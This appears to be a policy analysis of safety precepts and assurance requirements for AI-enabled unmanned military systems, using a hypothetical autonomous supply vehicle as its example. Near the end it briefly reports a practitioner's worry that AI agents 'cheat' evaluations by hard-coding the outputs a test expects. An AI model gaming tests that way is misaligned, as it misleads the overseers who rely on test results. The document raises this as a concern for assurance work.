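Several precepts require the system to enter a safe state, for example after an abort or a serious failure. The main text of the 2021 guide defines this as a state with an acceptable level of risk for the operational mode and environment, but the glossary defines it as a state in which the system can do no harm to people or other entities. In 2007, the Department of Defense used the acceptable-risk definition in both places, so the inconsistency arose later.

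"Safe state" is better read as a state of acceptable risk. The main text counts "weapons armed" as a safe state when the system is engaging a target, which would be impossible if a safe state had to be harmless. An aircraft in flight can always fall on somebody, so under the glossary's definition it could not reach a safe state until it landed. The glossary's definition still suits people who approach a vehicle to repair it, since they need to know that the motor is off and the weapons cannot fire.

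The choice affects the supply vehicle's new "link lost" event. A vehicle that stops in front of an emergency exit poses little risk on an ordinary day but a high risk during a fire. Under the acceptable-risk definition, the designers must consider where the vehicle stops and who accepts the remaining risk. If they don't, the result can resemble one of the guide's examples, in which an unmanned boat with a snapped steering cable entered its preset safe state and spun until it ran out of fuel. The Department of Defense notes that a remote shut-off switch would have been an alternative.

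### What counts as "appropriate and feasible"?

Between 2018 and 2021, several precepts became weaker. The earlier wording comes from the slides by Alex and by Demmick and Fornoff.

| Subject | 2018 draft | 2021 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control | the operator shall take full control on noticing unsafe behaviour | the operator should be able to take control, "as appropriate and feasible" |
| Aborting | the operator must be able to abort the mission | the operator should be able to abort it, "if appropriate and feasible" |
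| Learning mode | the operator shall switch it on or off to avoid hazards | the operator should be able to disable it |
| Partitioning | designers shall separate nondeterministic and safety-critical software | designers should separate safety-significant software "appropriately" |

The 2021 guide explains the first of these qualifications by noting that an operator may be unable to take control in some situations or environments. A submarine deep under water, for instance, may be out of radio contact for hours. The qualification also weakens the requirement less than it seems to, because DSP-8 separately requires every system to have an abort function, without mentioning feasibility. The best reading is therefore that designers must always build the function, even though circumstances may sometimes prevent the operator from using it.

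The precepts still set no threshold for how quickly a vehicle must respond to an abort command. Suppose one version of the faster supply vehicle begins to brake half a second after the operator presses the button, and another after five seconds. At full speed, the first travels 5 metres before braking and the second 50. The programme can state in both cases that the operator is able to abort the mission. The notes refer designers to human factors and other departmental guidance for the timing of the control.

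The Department of Defense keeps the precepts general on purpose, so that they apply to every kind of unmanned system and influence designs without dictating them. A single time limit would work badly. Aborting within one second is reasonable for a ground vehicle but impossible for the submarine, and a limit of several hours would be useless in the supply yard. The department expects each programme to derive its own requirements from the precepts and add others for its particular hazards.

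The drawback is that the programme sets its own standard for review. PSP-3 lets a programme tailor the precepts, and once the first major review has approved the tailored set, later reviews measure the system against it. A hurried programme will keep the phrase "as appropriate and feasible" where a careful one would specify "within half a second". The wording does not help a reviewer to object, because every precept in the 2021 lists uses "should". The 2007 lists mixed "shall" and "should" to reflect how concerned the safety community was about each point.

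### Signs of use

Outsiders cannot easily find out whether programmes follow the AI precepts. Under PSP-3, each programme should document its adherence and its deviations, with reasons, in the technical data package for design reviews, but programmes do not usually publish these packages. Neither the guide nor the announcement of its release names a programme that has applied the AI precepts, or a safety board that has rejected a design because of them. The Department of Defense announced that the update would better support the services' safety reviews, but that statement of purpose does not show how reviewers have used it.

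The 2007 guide disclosed more about the authority behind each precept. A study for that edition compared the 30 precepts with more than 115 policies, standards and other documents. It found no counterpart in departmental or service policy for 12 of the precepts, including the rules that a system must have a way to abort and that people should consider it unsafe until they have verified a safe state.

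The August 2021 guide has no such comparison, so readers cannot easily tell which of the AI precepts repeat a binding rule. OSP-8 and DSP-14 are exceptions because they cite specific paragraphs of Directive 3000.09. Those paragraphs are from the directive's 2012 edition, so a programme using the guide has to work out for itself which rules in the 2023 edition correspond to them.

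## What would precepts on AI decisions need to contain?

The 2021 US precepts let each programme decide what is "appropriate and feasible", which gives reviewers little basis for an objection. Better precepts would be specific enough for two reviewers to agree on whether a programme has met them. The scale in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) is a useful test of this. It rates guidance on a topic as explicit if it contains a direct mandate, assigns a role, sets a trigger for a decision or requires specific content. It rates general guidance as partial if it lacks the detail or triggers to manage a risk in a repeatable way.

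The eight requirements proposed below are meant to pass this test. Most of them are similar to provisions in existing standards and policies.

| Element | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision | list every decision the learned function may make, and who or what can refuse it | tests in which the function sends every other kind of command and the vehicle ignores it |
| Operating envelope | give each condition a limit, a way to detect a breach and a response | a trial of each breach |
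| Data | state for each hazard which data training and testing need | counts of examples per hazard, and checks of their labels |
| Residual uncertainty | before testing, state the highest acceptable failure rate, the confidence and the conditions | enough trials in those conditions |
| Independent limits | enforce a limit on each dangerous action outside the learned function | tests with a program that sends the worst possible commands in place of the function |
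| Updates | install no version that has not passed the tests for every hazard | results for each version, and a rehearsed return to the old one |
| Records | store enough to recompute the decisions that preceded an incident | a replay that reproduces the recorded outputs |
| Acceptance | name the person who accepts the remaining risk | a signed statement that identifies the weakest evidence |

### Binding rules and guidance

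The closest existing text is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Part 1 is a directive for the ministry's staff, in which "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" good practice. It covers AI in everything from drones to personnel software. A project that cannot comply may tailor the requirements if it assesses and manages the additional risk. In the cover note, the ministry said the directive was in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026.

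The European aviation regulator EASA has published guidance and proposals on AI but no binding specifications yet. Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, is guidance. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act, but these are generic. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply those specifications to particular fields of aviation. EASA did not mention the second proposal when it listed its recent work in September 2026.

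Several industry standards and academic methods are also relevant. In 2019, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE began work on a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI safety in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the safety argument for autonomous products. The University of York developed two methods for building safety arguments: AMLAS for a machine-learning component, and SACE for a whole autonomous system in its surroundings.

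| Document | Field | Force |
|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 Part 1 | UK defence | its "must" clauses bind the ministry's staff, and suppliers through their contracts |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | civil aviation | guidance |
| EASA proposals of November 2025 and June 2026 | civil aviation | proposed specifications and draft guidance |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | civil aviation | voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it |
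| ISO/PAS 8800 | road vehicles | the same |
| UL 4600 | autonomous products | the same |
| AMLAS and SACE | any | voluntary methods |

### The decision and the operating envelope

Under the first requirement, the entry for the supply vehicle's path function could read: "Once a second, the function selects a path and a speed within the mapped yard. It cannot start a journey, end a yield or raise a speed limit. The motor controller can reject any speed, and the operator can stop any journey." If the developers later use the person score to decide how closely the vehicle may pass somebody, that is a new decision and needs its own entry and hazard analysis.

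The UK Ministry of Defence already requires an analysis of how each system divides its functions between people and AI, for every mode and level of autonomy. EASA uses four levels, from AI that only processes information (Level 0) to AI that operates with little or no human intervention (Level 3). A level cannot replace the list of decisions, because one level can cover different decisions. For example, the vehicle's person detector, which decides whether somebody is there, and its path function, which decides where to drive, could both belong to Level 2, in which AI acts under human oversight.

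The operating envelope needs the same precision. For the supply vehicle, part of it might look like this:

| Condition | Limit | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | at least 50 lux | light sensor | stop and call the operator |
| Braking | at least 1 metre per second squared | comparison of expected and actual deceleration | reduce speed |
| Place | the mapped yard | position | stop |
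| Speed of people | at most 1.5 metres per second | none | none |

The last row shows a fault in the design. No sensor can detect that somebody is about to run, and a person running towards the vehicle at 4 metres per second covers 10 metres in the 2.5 seconds the vehicle needs to stop. The vehicle travels 3 metres in that time, so the gap closes by 13 metres, but the detector's limit is 8. The designers can extend the limit to 13 metres or reduce the top speed to about 1.1 metres per second. A rule against running in the yard would be weaker, because the vehicle cannot enforce it.

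Under JSP 936, a project must define the approved envelope, monitor the surroundings to check that the system stays inside it, and demonstrate safe behaviour outside it. SACE also has a separate stage for operation outside the intended context. EASA's framework also depends on a defined operating domain, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers receive no further guidance on how to define one.

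### Data and residual uncertainty

According to the UK Ministry of Defence, data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, the same four properties that AMLAS uses. Analysts can check these properties when they derive them from a hazard. For example, if the hazard is that the vehicle drives at somebody who is crouching, relevant data means pictures from the same type of camera at the same height. Complete data includes people who crouch, kneel and bend down, at all distances up to 8 metres and in all permitted lighting conditions. Accurate data requires two people to label each picture separately.

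Testers have to calculate how many examples of each class a balanced test set needs. If one person in 1,000 in the yard is crouching, a random sample of 30,000 people contains about 30 who are. Even if the detector finds all 30, the result supports only the claim that it misses fewer than 10% of crouching people. To support a miss rate below one in 1,000, the testers need 3,000 crouching people, far more than the random sample contains. The ministry also notes that rare classes may need to be over-represented. The testers must then weight the results by how common each class is in the yard before they estimate how often the detector fails there.

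Makers of road vehicles face the same task. An engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) was helping to develop ISO/PAS 8800, which the study describes as extending data life cycle management to the assurance of AI in vehicles.

JSP 936 comes close to requiring a limit on residual uncertainty. Projects must define performance targets and show that they meet them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure, but the ministry gives no numbers. JSP 936 suggests that a project may be able to argue that AI carries no more risk than the people or technology it replaces.

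This comparison can be no more reliable than the record of the old system. Suppose operators used to drive the supply vehicle by remote control and hit one person in 20,000 journeys. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anything from about one in 3,600 journeys to one in 790,000. A developer would prefer to be compared with the higher rate, and an injured worker's lawyer would prefer the lower one. The programme therefore has to set the target before the test results are known.

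An equal total can also hide a change in who bears the risk. If the learned function leads to fewer collisions with standing people and more with crouching people, the total may stay the same while mechanics, who crouch to repair vehicles in the yard, are in greater danger. A separate limit for each hazard prevents this.

### Limits, updates and records

The UK Ministry of Defence requires every project to constrain what its AI can do, for example by place, time or function, because people can quantify a risk better once it has bounds. Designers can test such a limit by replacing the learned function with a simple program. For example, the program can always command full speed towards the nearest person while designers check that the motor controller still holds the vehicle to 0.5 metres per second in the lane behind the lorries. The result remains valid after the learned function is retrained.

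When an AI is updated, the UK Ministry of Defence requires projects to test both existing and new behaviour, and to control versions of the data in the same way as versions of the AI. A project that moves its AI to different hardware must analyse how the two environments differ. The ministry also recommends that contracts address access to the data and algorithms. Without that access, a buyer who finds a mislabelled picture may have to pay whatever the supplier charges to retrain the network.

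CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that JSP 936 requires monitoring only "at an appropriate rate", and that this requirement has not yet led to concrete contract terms. A contract for the supply vehicle could set terms that both parties can check: the supplier may install no version that misses more than one person in 1,000 in any hazard group, and the operator must be able to restore the previous version within ten minutes.

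Britain's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook that includes templates for model cards, according to Whittaker in *AI and Defence*, a law firm's commentary. Model cards are short documents that describe a model's purpose, performance and risks. System cards do the same for the whole system and its environment. These cards help control updates if every new version requires a new card.

The existing texts are weakest on records. Part 1 of JSP 936 requires auditable evidence for management decisions and a documented origin for all data, but does not explicitly require a system to record its decisions for later investigation. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and the research organisation MITRE, calls for developers to establish the causes of incidents but does not list the data this requires.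 A UN regulation on automated lane keeping in cars is more specific and requires a recorder for events such as activation of the system or a request for the driver to take over. Those records show whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the software chose its path.

For the supply vehicle, investigators would need the camera pictures, the person scores, the mode, the operator's commands and the software version. At 10,000 bytes per picture and ten pictures a second, the pictures take up 6 megabytes per minute, so storing the last ten minutes takes only 60 megabytes. The network is frozen and normally deterministic, so engineers can feed it a stored picture and check that they get the recorded score. A system with a language model as planner would also have to store the text the model received and each action it chose, because a second run could produce a different plan.

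### The person who accepts the risk

In the UK, the required level of approval depends on the remaining ethical risk, which in this directive includes physical harm. Projects with the two highest of five ratings need approval from the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or in exceptional cases from a minister. Projects rated "major" go to a defence-wide committee, and individual organisations approve the rest. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major organisation in the ministry has also appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance.

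The rating has a serious weakness because it assumes that the controls work. The UK Ministry of Defence defines the remaining risk as the severity of a risk if the controls are "in place and working as intended". Suppose the supply vehicle's only protection against a collision is the person detector. If the detector works as intended, the risk is minor and a local manager can approve it, but nobody has established that it does. A better rule would base the rating on the failure rate that the evidence supports. The manager's superiors would then decide on the projects with the least evidence as well as those with the worst consequences.

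### An assurance case for the supply vehicle

The eight elements produce many documents. An assurance case organises them so that somebody can judge whether together they show that the system is safe enough. Kapusta and colleagues define an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. In their three-phase process, developers prepare the claims, establish them through repeated assessment and improvement, and maintain them while the system is in service. The main claim is always that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its purpose "without introducing unacceptable risks". UL 4600, AMLAS and SACE are also built around such arguments.

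The desired claim for the supply vehicle is that it will not strike a person within its operating envelope. No finite amount of evidence can show that this will never happen, so the claim needs a number. Suppose the owner chooses this one: when the vehicle drives itself within its envelope, it strikes a person on fewer than one in 100,000 journeys. The envelope here includes people who walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, and the owner accepts the risk from runners separately. The argument divides the claim into four parts:

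| Part of the claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle never drives itself while the latest report is "person". | the 50-step check of the transition table, and tests of the code | strong |
| After a "person" report, it stops before it reaches them. | the stopping calculation, brake tests and the supplier's failure records | strong |
| **Weakest link:** the detector reports every person in time. | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss | weak |
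| The vehicle stops when it leaves the envelope. | a trial of each breach | moderate |

A walker and the vehicle approach each other at 3.5 metres per second, and the vehicle needs 6.75 metres. The detector's range is 8 metres, so finding the person "in time" means finding them within about 0.36 seconds, or three pictures, after they come into range.

If the other three parts are true, the vehicle can strike somebody only when the detector misses them. The 3,000 staged encounters show, at 95% confidence, that the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000. If the vehicle meets a person on every second journey, it strikes somebody on fewer than one journey in 2,000. At 50 journeys a day, that could still mean one collision every 40 days. The claim is 50 times stronger than the evidence, so the testers would need 150,000 encounters without a miss to support it, which would take about four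 years at 100 a day.

The calculation also assumes that the staged encounters resemble those in the yard. *White paper* (2026), a perspective on the transfer of civilian research to defence, warns that adversaries and unexpected conditions in military use can undermine an assurance argument based only on testing.

The designers can add a second barrier instead of testing for four years. They reinstall the old scanner and reduce the vehicle's top speed to 1 metre per second, which makes long journeys take twice as long. The vehicle then needs only 3.25 metres to stop for somebody walking towards it. If the scanner brakes for every object within that distance, it causes far fewer needless stops than it would with a limit of 8 metres.

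If the scanner also misses one person in 1,000 and the two sensors fail independently, the vehicle strikes somebody on only one journey in two million. But if fog affects both, as in the earlier example of a camera and a radar, and both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters, the vehicle strikes somebody on one journey in 20,000 and again fails to meet the claim. The weakest part of the safety argument is now the assumption that the sensors fail independently, rather than the detector. The owner should therefore spend the next test budget on situations that could make both sensors miss a person, such as fog at the edge of the envelope or someone lying on the ground, too low for the scanner to detect.

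Assurance cases can go wrong when the people writing them set out to confirm that a system is safe. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", after some 30 years of successful flying, had undermined the safety case. A reviewer can partly protect against this if they are paid to find the weakest link and report directly to the person who accepts the risk.

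### General wording or numerical thresholds?

Authorities on both sides of the Atlantic have mostly chosen general wording. The UK Ministry of Defence considers it neither possible nor appropriate to prescribe how projects should resolve the differences between AI and traditional software. Kapusta and colleagues set no acceptable level of performance or risk, and leave developers to establish how stakeholders express their confidence. General wording allows the same text to apply to a submarine and a delivery robot. But two programmes can follow the same rules and still disagree on whether to accept the vehicle with evidence for one strike in 2,000 journeys.

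A numerical threshold would give reviewers something definite to enforce, but one number rarely suits every system. If the threshold allows a vehicle to strike a person on one journey in a million, a single vehicle making 50 journeys a day would do so about once every 55 years at that rate, and a fleet of 1,000 would do so every 20 days. A threshold can also require more evidence than anybody can collect, and programmes may then use optimistic assumptions in place of the missing evidence.

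The better solution is a general precept that requires each programme to choose its own numerical target, justify it and fix it before testing. Someone outside the programme should approve the target, because otherwise a programme that expects poor test results will choose an easy one. A safety board could publish default targets for common types of vehicle and require programmes to justify any departure from them.

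### Prohibition or limits?

Some people would keep AI out of functions with the most severe potential consequences. A prohibition is easy to understand and doesn't rely on evidence that may be inadequate. The 2021 US guide takes this approach to the release of weapons. But a prohibition depends on a definition of AI, and programmes will dispute whether their systems count as AI. The prohibition could also exclude a simple classifier that engineers can read while permitting conventional software that is too complicated for anybody to understand.

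A permanent ban on a learned function could also keep a more dangerous alternative in use. EASA points out that some uses of AI demonstrably improve safety, and Waymo's record supports this for driving. If remote operators strike a person on one journey in 20,000 and the learned function would do so on one in 200,000, the ban causes nine of every ten collisions that occur under it.

Limits preserve the benefit of a learned function where designers can check it from outside, but not where its purpose is recognition, as in the Navy's delivery robots. The UK Ministry of Defence has a rule that "AI must not be adopted" where the assurance risk is too high, but it does not say how high that is. The elements above could make the rule definite by barring a programme from using a learned function for an action that could kill somebody until it has either an independent limit on that action or enough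 evidence for the function's stated failure rate.

Regulators can also gain experience gradually. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that EASA wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". The supply vehicle could spend its first year in a fenced part of the yard, where its developers could learn how often it fails to detect a dummy without putting anybody in danger. This would delay its use in the rest of the yard, and the results would apply there only if conditions were similar.

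### Prescribed process or demonstrated performance?

ARP6983/ED-324 and much of EASA's guidance concentrate on how developers write requirements, select data, train the model and verify it. The alternative is to let developers work as they like and judge the finished system by its results. The UK Ministry of Defence combines these approaches by prescribing steps for the whole life of a system while also arguing that, when nobody can explain an individual decision, the system's effectiveness and performance are what matter.

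Process rules can catch faults that tests are unlikely to reveal, such as a data set in which every worker wears a reflective vest. They also create paperwork that may have little to do with safety. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) illustrates this problem with an invented organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. In its assessment, 89.9% of entries conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of the conforming entries reached the high-assurance category. These figures do not measure how common the problem is, because the organisation is invented and the categories are the paper's own.

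A performance rule lets developers find better methods, and it is harder to satisfy with paperwork. But developers may fit the system to the test. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* wanted evaluations to check whether AI agents were "cheating", for example by hard-coding the outputs a test expects. Performance tests also soon become impractical as the permitted failure rate falls. For the supply vehicle's detector, the practical limit is not far below one miss in 1,000 encounters.

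Precepts should therefore require developers to demonstrate performance as far as testing allows, and to follow a prescribed process beyond that. However, nobody knows how much the process adds. Using two independent labellers is a good reason to expect fewer misses than one in 1,000, but there is no accepted method for estimating how many fewer. Regulators could begin to find out by recording which steps each developer followed and later comparing the failure rates of the systems in service.
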